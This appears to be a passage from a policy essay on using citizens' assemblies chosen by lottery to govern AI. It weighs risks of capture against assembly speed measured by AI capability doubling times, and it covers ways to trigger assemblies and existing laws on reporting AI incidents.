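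The staff are the most valuable people to influence in any permanent scheme because they help with the evidence, the facilitation and the recruitment. Choosing members by lottery does not protect the staff from influence, or the follow-up stage, when officials decide what to do with the report. French airlines and advertisers did most of their lobbying at that stage and aimed it at ministries.

### Long terms, short terms

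The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues in *A Lottocratic Political System Would Empower Ordinary People* (2025) that wealthy donors dominate both main American parties. He would replace the elected legislature with many smaller ones. Their members would be chosen by lottery, and each legislature would make law on a single subject, such as agriculture or health care. The Boston Globe's *The case for governing by lottery* (2012) describes his proposed chambers as having 200 to 500 people, while his 2024 book proposes 20 legislatures of 450 people each, according to Boston Review's *Lottocracy*.

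Members would serve three years, and a third would be replaced each year. In the version with 450 seats, 150 members would be new each year, and the 300 experienced members would choose which proposals to take up from those that advocacy and citizens' groups put forward. The legislature would then hear from experts, campaigners and people affected before debating and voting. A separate assembly of veteran members would oversee the choice of speakers. Guerrero suggests paying members at least $100,000 a year, or 10% more than their usual income if that is higher.

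His design is meant to combine memory with resistance to capture. Members concentrate on one subject for three years, always have experienced colleagues, and never need money for a campaign. Boston Review's critic doubts that either part works. Three years may be too short for members to learn to judge experts on a very technical subject, and whatever they learn leaves with them. Industries would have the time and staff to write proposals for the legislature that regulates them, and could swamp it with harmless ones to crowd out stricter rules. A citizen who wanted to monitor all 20 legislatures would need something like a political party, with a view on every subject.

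Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, make the most systematic case against such plans. They argue that an elected politician who wants to stay in office can reward a donor only so far before voters object. Someone chosen by lottery leaves on a fixed date however they behave, so the seat is a single chance to profit. A trade association need not bribe anyone if it is known for giving good jobs to helpful former members, because current members can expect the same reward for helping.

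Shorter terms reduce that danger because lobbyists have less time to build relationships and members have less influence to sell. But Landa and Pevnick argue that shorter terms also give officials more influence over members. New members know much less than the civil servants who brief them and have to rely on what they are told. Officials who dislike a decision can also delay it until the members have gone. Longer terms make members harder for officials to manage but more worthwhile for lobbyists to cultivate, so adjusting the length of service can't remove both risks.

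They consider and reject three defences. A sense of civic duty would restrain some members, but the system would depend on people giving up large personal gains. Severe punishment for misconduct, which many historical systems used, would make cautious people refuse to serve, and the group would no longer resemble the public. Resemblance offers limited protection, because members of any background share an interest in their own pay and can do favours for a small industry without most voters noticing.

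Nicolaidis, by contrast, thinks that quick rotation leaves lobbies too little time to capture members. She proposes 300 members, with a third replaced every six months, and says that permanence would let the assembly learn from one round to the next. Both claims can be true, but because members would leave after 18 months, most of the long-term learning would belong to staff, who are the source of the risk that Landa and Pevnick associate with rapid rotation.

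A large chamber partly protects against companies buying members' votes. In a chamber of 450, a company would need 226 votes for a majority, and a stream of former members moving into well-paid jobs in one industry would be hard to hide. The danger is greater if a few people hold the important positions. Owen and Smith warn that outside groups would particularly target committee chairs in a chamber chosen by lottery, and that members would have no political party watching them for signs of outside influence.

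The existing bodies can't settle the dispute, because almost all of them only advise. Landa and Pevnick expect little pressure on members whose conclusions have no official force, and the French case, where businesses mostly lobbied ministries, is consistent with this. The lack of scandals among assembly members is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if their decisions were binding. If an assembly could order an AI company to withdraw a product, the company would have a new reason to court the assembly's members.

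Landa and Pevnick do see a use for advisory groups: a well-informed random sample can alert voters when policy has drifted from what people would want after some thought. They think the public should treat the group's conclusions as useful evidence without being obliged to defer to them, because the more influence an assembly has, the more there is to gain from corrupting it.

### Dividing the work among several bodies

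If nobody can find the right length of term for one body, a designer can use several bodies with different terms. Terrill Bouricius, a long-standing advocate of sortition, takes this approach in *Democracy Through Multi-Body Sortition* (2013). He identifies five conflicts that no single group can resolve, including the one between frequent rotation, which resists corruption, and longer service, which builds knowledge. He borrows from Athens, where one group chosen by lot prepared business and others approved laws or judged cases.

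| Body | Who serves and for how long | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda Council | Drawn from willing people, for a fixed term | Chooses the subjects that need a law |
| Interest Panels | About 12 volunteers each, with as many panels as people will fill | Draft proposals |
| Review Panel | About 150 drawn from willing people, for overlapping terms of perhaps three years | Holds hearings in one policy area and writes the final bill |
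| Policy Jury | At least 400 people called up by lottery, for about a week at most | Hears both sides and votes in secret, without discussion |
| Rules Council | Chosen by lottery, perhaps only from people who have served before | Sets procedures for the other bodies |
| Oversight Council | Chosen by lottery | Judges whether staff are fair, and can dismiss them |

The people who serve long enough to learn a subject and meet its lobbyists have no final vote. That vote belongs to people who serve too briefly to be worth lobbying, and because the ballot is secret, anyone who bribed them couldn't check how they voted. Volunteers can contribute ideas but can't pass them. The Oversight Council addresses staff influence directly, because it has no policy work to distract it and doesn't need the staff's goodwill to finish a report.

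Some of Landa and Pevnick's reasoning still applies. They discuss a proposal in which a randomly chosen chamber could only accept or reject bills from an elected one, and observe that the elected chamber would only need to offer something better than the existing law. The Policy Jury can also only accept or reject, so a Review Panel under an industry's influence could write a weak bill, and the jury would pass it because a weak rule is better than none. One remedy is to offer the jury more than one bill. Equality by Lot's *Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy* (2025) proposes that large, short-lived juries choose among several options put forward by elected legislators.

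East Belgium already has part of Bouricius's design. Its council chooses topics and checks follow-up, while separate assemblies write the recommendations. But the council also has to supervise the secretary, and its members told Junius they did not have time to do most of the work themselves. An Oversight Council would have the same problem unless its members were paid for real working days.

Owen and Smith rely more on chance. They would recruit about 6,000 people, the size of the pool from which Athens drew its jurors, and renew the pool every one or two years. For each bill, organisers would draw an assembly of 150 to 300 from the pool and assign people to subjects by lot. Nobody could serve in two consecutive sessions. A lobbyist who wanted ten friendly members in an assembly of 200 would have to win over about 300 people, because each has a one in 30 chance of a seat, and would not know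 which of them would serve. Nicolaidis has since welcomed the idea. In GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens*, she suggests a pool of 5,000 or even 10,000 for the EU.

In Owen and Smith's scheme, assemblies would only respond to an agenda set elsewhere. The two found no successful precedent for a group chosen by lottery that both set an agenda and scrutinised the results, and they expect members who compete over priorities to form factions. Facilitators would be drawn by lot for each session. A central office, independent of government, would organise everything and appoint an advisory board to oversee the learning materials.

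Landa and Pevnick single out that office as a likely source of manipulation. Owen and Smith accept that capture remains possible but argue that random assignment dilutes it. Random assignment protects well against outsiders who want to reach particular members, but poorly against the office, because the office helps prepare the materials for every assembly. Bouricius's Oversight Council would help most with this weakness, and a designer could add one to a large pool.

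### What happened when US states limited terms

Landa and Pevnick note that they can't test their argument on a real lottocracy, since none exists. American state legislatures provide a rough substitute. In the early 1990s, 21 states adopted term limits for legislators, and by 2002 the limits had begun to force members out in 11 of those states. This let political scientists compare legislatures that lost experienced members to the limits with legislatures that kept them.

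John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed legislators in all 50 states in 2002 and published the results in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (2006). Term limits had almost no effect on the kinds of people who won seats, but they shifted power over legislation from majority-party leaders and committee chairs to governors and the bureaucracy. Legislators under term limits also reported paying less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns.

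Thad Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* (2005) supports the same conclusion, finding that term limits weakened legislatures in budget negotiations with governors. A governor's office has the officials who wrote last year's figures, while a legislature full of newcomers is badly placed to challenge them.

Both works support the half of Landa and Pevnick's argument that concerns officials. They are much weaker evidence about lobbyists, who do not appear among the main winners in the 2002 survey. The survey also measured influence by asking legislators, whose impressions may be wrong. States that adopted limits may already have differed from the others.

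The comparison with citizens' assemblies is loose in other ways. Term limits typically allow state legislators six to twelve years in a chamber, several times longer than anyone serves on East Belgium's council, and legislators have salaries, parties and often plans to run for another office. If legislators with eight years' experience lose influence to officials, citizens with one year's experience should lose more. But assemblies rarely negotiate a budget line by line. Their members need enough knowledge to ask good questions and notice evasive answers, which takes less time to acquire.

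### Fair selection across successive panels

Rotation also determines which residents get a turn. Kalaycı and Micha treat each person as a point in a space where a short distance means that two people could represent each other well. Organisers fix the number of panels and the size of each, and the method then chooses the members of all of them, with nobody serving twice. The model has three requirements:

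- Every resident has the same chance of serving at some point, equal to the total number of seats divided by the population.
- In each panel, any group large enough to deserve a seat has a member reasonably close to it. With 25 seats, that means any group with at least one twenty-fifth of the population.
- After each panel, the same rule applies to everyone who has served so far, as if they had all sat together in one large panel.

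East Belgium's figures show what the third requirement adds, assuming that all 77,000 residents are eligible and that the region holds five assemblies of 25 people per legislative term.

| Assemblies held | People who have served | Smallest group owed a representative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 3,080 |
| 2 | 50 | 1,540 |
| 3 | 75 | 1,027 |
| 4 | 100 | 770 |
| 5 | 125 | 616 |

Each resident's chance of serving during the five-year term is 125 in 77,000, or one in 616. A group of 700 people is therefore not entitled to a seat in any single assembly, but it should have had a representative by the end of the term.

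The value of a guarantee of "close" representation depends on the multiple of distance it allows and the traits used to measure distance. Suppose the organisers consider only where people live, and everyone in a village of 616 lives within one kilometre of a central house. If the method guarantees a representative within five times that distance, a panel member who lives five kilometres from the nearest villager is close enough, and might well come from the next village. Organisers who measured age and address but not occupation could meet the guarantee without seating a nurse.

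In the method that meets all three requirements, the guaranteed bound loosens fourfold with each added panel, so after five panels it is about 256 times looser than after one. In a region as small as East Belgium, this bound guarantees nothing useful, although actual panels could be much better than the worst case. Another of Kalaycı and Micha's methods chooses all 125 people first and then divides them into five panels. Each panel and the full set are then representative within a constant bound, but the combined members of the first two or three panels may not be.

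Choosing all the members at the start creates practical problems that the mathematics leaves out. Someone would hold a list of the members for the next five years, and a lobbyist who obtained it would have far longer to befriend them than in a normal assembly. The Athenians avoided this by assigning jurors to courtrooms at the last moment. Many people on the list would also move away or lose interest, and Assos and colleagues' figures suggest that those with the least money and security would drop out first.

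The rule that nobody serves twice gives more people a turn, but it also means that no panel includes anyone who served on an earlier one. East Belgium puts former assembly members on a separate council, which makes their experience available to the next assembly without taking up any of its seats.

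## Speed: deliberation measured against AI progress

East Belgium keeps experienced people on its council, yet at least ten months still passed between the choice of topic for its sixth assembly and parliament's answer. The table below breaks the same period into stages, in months, for the cases with enough dates.

| Process | Preparation | First session to report | Report to official answer | Total |
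|---|---|---|---|---|
| French climate convention | 5.3 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 21.5 |
| Snohomish County, AI | 9 to 10 | 2 | None after 5 | Over 16 |
| Brussels, motorbike noise | 5, including sessions | Included at left | 6 to 9 allowed | 11 to 14 |
| Paris, homelessness bill | None | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| East Belgium, emotional skills | 8, including sessions | Included at left | At least 2.5 | At least 10.5 |
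| Paris, parents' convention | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The table counts time from when the authority announces the process or settles the subject. For Paris, it instead counts from the opening of the cohort's year for the homelessness bill and from the mayor's election for the parents' convention. The table omits Taiwan and the Belgian foreign ministry because neither seems to have given its panel a point-by-point answer.

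Meetings take up very little of this time. The French members met on about 21 of the 657 days between Macron's announcement and the government's bill, or 3%. Snohomish's members met on three weekends in a process that has lasted more than 16 months. Some of the waiting is useful, as when the French convention's advisers assessed proposals between sessions. But in both cases, the months before the first session and after the last one add up to more time than the deliberation. NICE also had a seven-month wait after its three-day meeting on severity.

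An organiser who wants a faster assembly should keep the members' hours as they are and shorten the stages before and after deliberation. Paris has already removed most of the delay before deliberation, since its members are in place before a question arises. Its homelessness bill still took a year because the cohort works to an annual calendar.

### How many doublings fit into a cycle

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals needed. The agent's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve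 crosses 50%. A GPT-5 agent, added in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

METR (2026) found that the best horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Recent progress looks faster. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If that model's horizon was about 16 hours, the best horizon had grown sevenfold in the nine months since GPT-5, or doubled roughly every three months. This is a rough guess at the fast end of the range, because it rests on only two models and METR changed its set of tasks in between.

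Dividing the cycle time by the doubling time gives the number of doublings an assembly has to live through before it gets an answer.

| Process | Cycle (months) | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 3 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, parents' convention | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| East Belgium, emotional skills | 10.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Paris, homelessness bill | 12 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Snohomish County, so far | 16 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
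| French climate convention | 21.5 | 3.1 | 7.2 |

If an assembly on the French schedule opened when AI agents could manage two-hour tasks, they could manage 17-hour tasks by the time the government replied, assuming the slower rate of progress. At the faster rate, they could manage tasks of about 290 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. Even during the quickest process in the table, the length of tasks they could manage would grow by half a doubling.

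In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error is plausible for long tasks, because in January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

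Successive doublings of the time horizon are not always equally difficult either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between time horizon and difficulty is close to regular, so the recent doublings are at least comparable with one another. METR's staff also have doubts about the measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add in the title that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

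Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares horizons projected from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report about AI used in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's internal figure was growing much more slowly. Real work is messier than a test with a clear right answer. If Naam is right, the table overstates what an assembly loses.

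The Remote Labor Index is a useful check because it uses real work. It gives AI agents paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months, about four doublings, which is close to the faster rate in the table. It can double only once more because it cannot exceed 100%.

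An assembly that opened in October 2025 to advise on protecting freelancers would have read in its information kit that AI failed 39 projects in 40. At East Belgium's pace, the official response would have arrived around September 2026, when the briefing would have been badly out of date. That would have undermined the assembly's advice on which trades were safe, but not its advice on whether freelancers deserve notice before a client replaces them with AI.

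### The nineteen days in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The Express Tribune published the Reuters account of the episode as *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

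The whole episode lasted 19 days, while the fastest complete cycle in the table, the Paris parents' convention, took 108. DemocracyNext's ordinary timetable would have put the first session of a new assembly in October. Taiwan's ministry came closest to the required speed, taking less than four weeks from its text messages to its afternoon online session. A similar process might have delivered an opinion about when Anthropic was switching the models back on.

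No plausible rule change would have let a citizens' assembly decide this case. Citizens might still have been able to influence it, because "deciding what to do about AI" covers at least four tasks with very different deadlines.

### Four jobs with different deadlines

An assembly can set values, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, before any incident occurs. If its advice is general enough, a year's delay does little harm. NICE's principle on patients' age, for example, outlasted the panel that shaped it. An assembly is already fast enough to set values, provided someone asks it early.

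Citizens' assemblies are least suited to diagnosing AI incidents, which means finding out what the system did, whether it could happen again and how far the problem extends. METR's specialists need at least one to two weeks of calendar time for a single time-horizon evaluation, even with the tasks and software already built. An assembly of thirty members of the public would have to learn the field before it could start.

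Assembly members would also see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret it. An assembly relying on the published version would have had the conclusions without much of the evidence needed to question them.

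Responsibility for choosing an emergency response is harder to assign. The choice involves values, because someone has to weigh a security risk against the harm to everyone who depends on a model. But it has to be made within days, so an assembly can only set limits in advance.

It helps to try the idea on the June case. Suppose that in 2025 an American assembly had recommended four rules, and Congress had passed them:

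- An emergency order against an AI model lapses after 14 days unless the department renews it.
- The department publishes a reason with each order and each renewal.
- Hospitals and emergency services get a few days to move to another system.
- An independent body reviews every order within six months.

The June order would have lapsed on 26 June, four days before the department lifted it. Officials would have had to either renew it and explain themselves in public or let the models return early. The assembly would have affected the outcome without meeting in June. Snohomish County's emergency ordinance on data centres has this kind of built-in limit.

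The rules would still have left the department to make the hardest judgement, which is whether a particular model is dangerous enough to justify an order. An official could cite national security and publish a reason too vague for anyone to test. If an investigation needed three weeks, a 14-day limit would force a decision on incomplete evidence. Citizens who have never seen an AI emergency may well choose the wrong time limit, for the same reason that Snohomish's members could not agree on an error rate.

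So limits set in advance solve the part of the problem that can be handled the same way in every emergency, such as how long an order lasts, who has to hear the reasons and who reviews it. They need a court or legislature willing to enforce them. They are a poor substitute for judging each case, and they need revising when the facts behind them change.

Assemblies are much better suited to reviewing decisions afterwards. They would judge whether officials and the company acted properly given what they knew at the time, and a new model wouldn't make that judgment out of date. On DemocracyNext's four-month timetable, a review called on 1 July 2026 could have held its first session in early November and finished a five-week process in early December. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 by then. That matters little for judging what the Commerce Department did in June, though the lessons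 would come late for anyone handling the next order.

The main obstacle to such a review is access to information. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was withholding details of how it tests models. Without a legal right to see the file, a reviewing assembly would have to rely on press reports and whatever Anthropic chose to disclose.

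### Recruiting the members before the question

A government could run the lottery once a year, give the members basic training on AI and the law, and keep them on call. When a question came up, the secretariat would only need to update the briefing. With one week for the update, five for deliberation, as in Brussels and Snohomish, and ten for a reasoned reply, as in East Belgium's parliament, the process would take 16 weeks. That is just under four months, or about half of a seven-month doubling time.

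The officials now take ten of the 16 weeks. Shortening the five weeks of deliberation to a single weekend, as Meta's forums do, would save less than a third of the total and would remove most of the members' time to think. A parliament could save more by committing staff in advance to draft the reply while the members are still meeting. Paris already does something similar, though it makes the process somewhat less open.

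A panel on call has problems of its own. Snohomish lost 11 of its 40 recruits in a process with only three weekends, and people who wait a year for a summons will move, change jobs or lose interest. Organisers would need a long list of reserves and would have to recheck conflicts of interest each time they called the panel, because someone with no connection to an AI company in January may be working for one by June. Members trained on particular products will arrive with outdated knowledge and more confidence than newcomers.

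A standing forum that met every month would cut the average wait further, to two weeks. Toronto's planning panel, which met every six to nine weeks, is a rough precedent. Even at the fast rate, a monthly forum on AI would meet three times per doubling, so it would be well suited to checking whether last year's advice still fits, a job nobody had in the earlier cases. Members could hear what had changed, compare it with the assumptions behind an existing rule, and say whether the rule needed review by a full assembly.

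A monthly AI forum would be much worse at writing new rules. Meeting one day a month gives members 12 days a year, divided among whatever topics officials bring them. East Belgium's council, which also meets about once a month, leaves most of the work to its staff, and an AI forum would probably come to do the same.

### Consultation first, deliberation later

Landemore would accept a rougher answer to get it sooner. Her plan has three tiers that run at different speeds. In the first, AI models ask people, through the chatbots they already use, what they want AI to do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Landemore thinks this could produce a draft text within months, broken down by region so that real disagreements stay visible. In the second, people from around the world test and correct the draft in live online discussions with AI facilitators. In the third, countries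 hold their own citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces what came before.

The plan orders its tiers cleverly. It produces at least a draft even if AI moves too fast for the later tiers to happen, and the slower bodies take over if there is more time than people fear.

Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy, because the people who use these chatbots are a large but possibly unrepresentative part of humanity. She replies that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and later generations corrected the exclusion without discarding the texts. Those corrections took generations, and the plan exists because AI may not allow that long, which weakens the comparison. The first draft would also frame the later assemblies' work, because their members would start by amending a text that the companies'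 own models had written. This would give the sponsors the same control over the question that Meta has in its forums.

Landemore herself raises a related worry. The Economist compared 25 leading AI models with the World Values Survey, which covers people in 88 countries, and found that the models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent and understated moral differences between societies. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they took and dropped, though a few companies would still own all the models.

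### AI mediators and AI delegates

Organisers could also keep the human members and use AI to run their discussions, as Taiwan's ministry did in 2024. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known experiment in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They trained a language model to read a small group's written opinions and draft a statement that everyone in the group could support. The participants criticised the draft and the model revised it. More than 5,700 people took part. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views tended to move closer together. A sample matched to the British population gave similar results.

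Participants preferred the model only 56% of the time, but it just needs to be about as good as a good mediator and available to a thousand groups on the same evening. However, the participants wrote to the mediator and did not talk to one another, so the experiment is better evidence that AI can find wording people accept than that it can replace a conversation.

The more radical idea is to replace the participants too, giving each person an AI delegate that would argue for their views against other people's delegates. Such a debate could finish in minutes, and repeating it after every new model release would cost very little.

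At Meta's forum on AI glasses, opposition to unprompted recording rose from 55% to 73% over the event, which is a reason for caution about relying on delegates. Accurate delegates, briefed on what each person thought on the first morning, would have reported the 55%. They might have found good arguments about bystanders, but the people they represented would not have heard those arguments or changed their minds. OpenAI's grant teams also found that opinions could shift from one day to the next, so a delegate would need constant updating to stay accurate.

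An AI delegate could be trained to predict what the person it represents would think after deliberating. Checking each prediction would require holding the deliberation, but checking a sample might help. Organisers could run delegates for 10,000 people, hold a real assembly with 100 of them, and compare those 100 people's final views with their delegates' predictions.

Using software to deliberate for members would also give them less reason to defend the result. Members who have argued their way to a conclusion will defend it, as they did in East Belgium, where they questioned ministers in public, and in France, where they came back to grade the government. People who used software to produce a compromise overnight have much less reason to turn up. The time saved is also small, because in the 16-week timetable above, instant deliberation would still leave 11 weeks, almost all spent waiting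 for the official answer.

### Proposals for a standing assembly on AI

Several groups now want a permanent body. On 26 March 2026, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Data and AI Exchange*, 99 people from Scottish and British public life spent a day discussing what the Scottish and UK governments' plans for AI would require. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026), which resulted from the event, makes 16 recommendations. One is that the UK government set up a standing citizens' assembly on AI and society, with lasting resources, that includes the people most affected by AI decisions, among them children.

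The 99 participants came from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They were stakeholders rather than a lottery sample, and the university wrote the recommendations itself, drawing on their discussions. The proposal is therefore good evidence that people who work with AI policy see a gap. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute is better evidence of what the public wants. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* cites the survey's finding that 60% of UK adults feel they have no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

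The university's announcement gives no timetable for the assembly's work and no deadline for ministers to reply. Both would determine whether the assembly was faster than a series of one-off bodies. A permanent staff could remove much of the preparation, but the time saved would be lost if a minister took eight months to reply.

Other proposals are international. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) set out five options, including a global assembly. Another, called deliberative review, would hold regional panels before a global summit or scientific report and send public delegates to present the results. This helps with speed because summit dates are known long in advance, so organisers can schedule the panels to finish in time. Without such planning, a panel can report after the decision has been made, as Belgium's panel on AI did when it presented its messages four days after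 the Council had approved the AI Act.

The group also ran a workshop on making the Global Citizens' Assembly permanent at a July 2024 conference in Oxford. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly* (2024) traces that idea to a first global assembly at the COP26 climate summit in 2021. The Citizens' Track on AI, for which Connected by Data is interim secretariat, has since started locally, with workshops in September 2026 to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies on AI. Local groups with a ready-made method could meet quickly, but someone would still have to take their conclusions to a body with the power to act on them.

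Landemore and Audrey Tang propose the most ambitious purpose for assemblies, helping to set the pace of AI development. Their essay of 23 September 2026 followed a burst of agreement among AI companies. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

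Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt to explain why agreement has not stopped it. Hunters who stay together can bring down a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so hunters leave only when they doubt the others will stay. Similarly, each company and government would do better if all of them slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone. Each needs a way to verify what the others are doing, and a witness that all sides believe. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the companies and using the companies' own standards could reassure a rival government. They look to a global citizens' assembly, independent of both companies and governments, for that credibility.

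The argument holds only if everyone would rather slow down together than race. A government that thought the first country to build a much more powerful AI would permanently dominate the others might prefer to race even if it trusted its rivals to slow down. A witness confirming that those rivals had slowed down could not change its mind. The assembly would also depend on technical evaluators for its facts, and METR's experience with redactions shows that it might see little of the evidence. It could still judge whether the evaluators had enough access and whether the companies had kept their public promises. That work needs regular meetings over years, so a one-off assembly would be the wrong design.

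### Slowing AI instead

If AI moves too fast for deliberation, slowing AI may be more sensible than speeding up deliberation. Either halving Snohomish's 16-month cycle or doubling AI's seven-month doubling time would cut the number of doublings during the cycle from 2.3 to about 1.1.

But faster deliberation can only reduce the delay so far. With AI doubling every three months, an assembly that reached its conclusions instantly would still fall about three quarters of a doubling behind during the ten weeks a parliament needs to reply. Slowing AI progress has no such limit, and it would help everyone else who has to keep up, including courts, regulators and METR's own testers. It would also let members keep all their time to think.

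The case against relying on a slowdown is that it needs the agreement of people who have so far only said they want one. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high on the Remote Labor Index as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A county or regional parliament can recruit a panel next month, before it is needed, without asking Washington, Beijing or any company.

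Governments can also slow particular uses of AI within their own borders, which would give a panel recruited in advance time to work. Snohomish County took a single day in June to stop new data-centre applications. A similar six-month pause on one use of AI, such as automated decisions about benefits, would cover the panel's full 16 weeks and leave ten weeks to turn its advice into a rule. Six months would be too short without a panel already in place. Snohomish's AI assembly took longer than that to get from the council's vote to its first session.

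## What should trigger an assembly

Recruiting a panel in advance saves no time if nobody convenes it. NICE's council could lapse because no rule required anyone to convene it, and the new mayor of Paris passed over the city's standing assembly when he had an urgent question. From East Belgium to Snohomish County, citizens' bodies met on scheduled dates or because politicians, residents or council members picked a subject. None met because an AI system had crossed a measured level of ability, although companies and regulators now collect figures that could be used to trigger an assembly.

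### Seven kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who can set it off | Who can block it | How early it fires | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Nobody has to; the date arrives | Whoever controls the budget | On average, half an interval after a change | Choose a harmless topic, or a date after the real decision |
| Official's decision | A minister, mayor or president | The same person | Often late, once pressure has built up | Ask a safe question, or use the assembly to put off a decision |
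| Petition | Residents with enough signatures | Politicians, where they can decline | After many people have noticed a problem | Pay for signatures |
| Vote of a standing body | Its members | Staff who prepare its agenda | Within weeks, if it meets monthly | Win over a few members or the staff |
| Reported incident | A company, or a member of the public | A company that classes the event as minor | After something has gone wrong | Argue over definitions, or bury the office in trivial reports |
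| Capability threshold | Whoever runs the test | A company that withholds access | Possibly before any harm | Keep the score on the right side of the line |
| Expiry of a law | Nobody has to | A legislature that renews it early | On a date fixed in advance | Renew it each time without debate |

A calendar trigger is the hardest to block quietly because nobody has to admit a mistake for it to work. But it is slow, because with one session a year, the average wait after a capability jump is six months, or about two doublings at the faster rate of AI progress. The assembly also has to meet before the decision is made, and Belgium's panel on AI met too late.

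It would be better to hold an assembly soon after new evidence is published. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed a yearly report on advanced AI, led by independent scientists, alongside a broader UN report every few years. The yearly report was modelled on one that the British government commissioned in 2023, which had no way of taking in the public's views. A citizens' panel held a month after each yearly report would supply those views, and its members would start with a current briefing that no sponsor had written for them. The Citizens' Track on AI is trying something similar with a recurring UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for building a citizens' track into the next one.

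Petitions have been weak in practice, though they look more democratic. East Belgium dropped its 100-signature threshold because residents rarely reached it, and Brussels politicians can turn down a petition with 1,000 signatures. AI companies could also influence petitions, because they can reach the public directly. A chatbot with a million users in a city could show them all a link to a petition, and if one in a thousand signed, it would meet the Brussels threshold. Organisers would need to check that signatories were real residents and publish who had paid for the campaign.

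The expiry of a law deserves more attention as a trigger. Rules about AI can go out of date without any incident or sudden jump in capability, because the systems improve a little each month. For a temporary limit such as Snohomish County's pause on data centres, a legislature could allow one renewal by ordinary vote but require a citizens' assembly to report before the next. Opponents would then have an incentive to delay the report until the limit lapsed. The law could reduce that incentive by keeping the limit in force until the report arrives, up to a final deadline.

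### Alarms that already exist

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (statute text from Counsel Stack, a legal research site). New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

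| Signal | Who receives it, and when | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report, California | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | The office reviews it and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government |
| Incident report, New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The department may pass it to other agencies |
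| Alert from the EU's scientific panel | The European Commission, with no fixed deadline | The Commission may investigate the model |
| Capability level in a company's safety framework | The company itself, when it tests a model | The company reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use |

Both states also require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident threatens someone's life. The EU alert comes from a panel of independent experts created by the AI Act. The panel can send one when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the act's conditions for "systemic risk".

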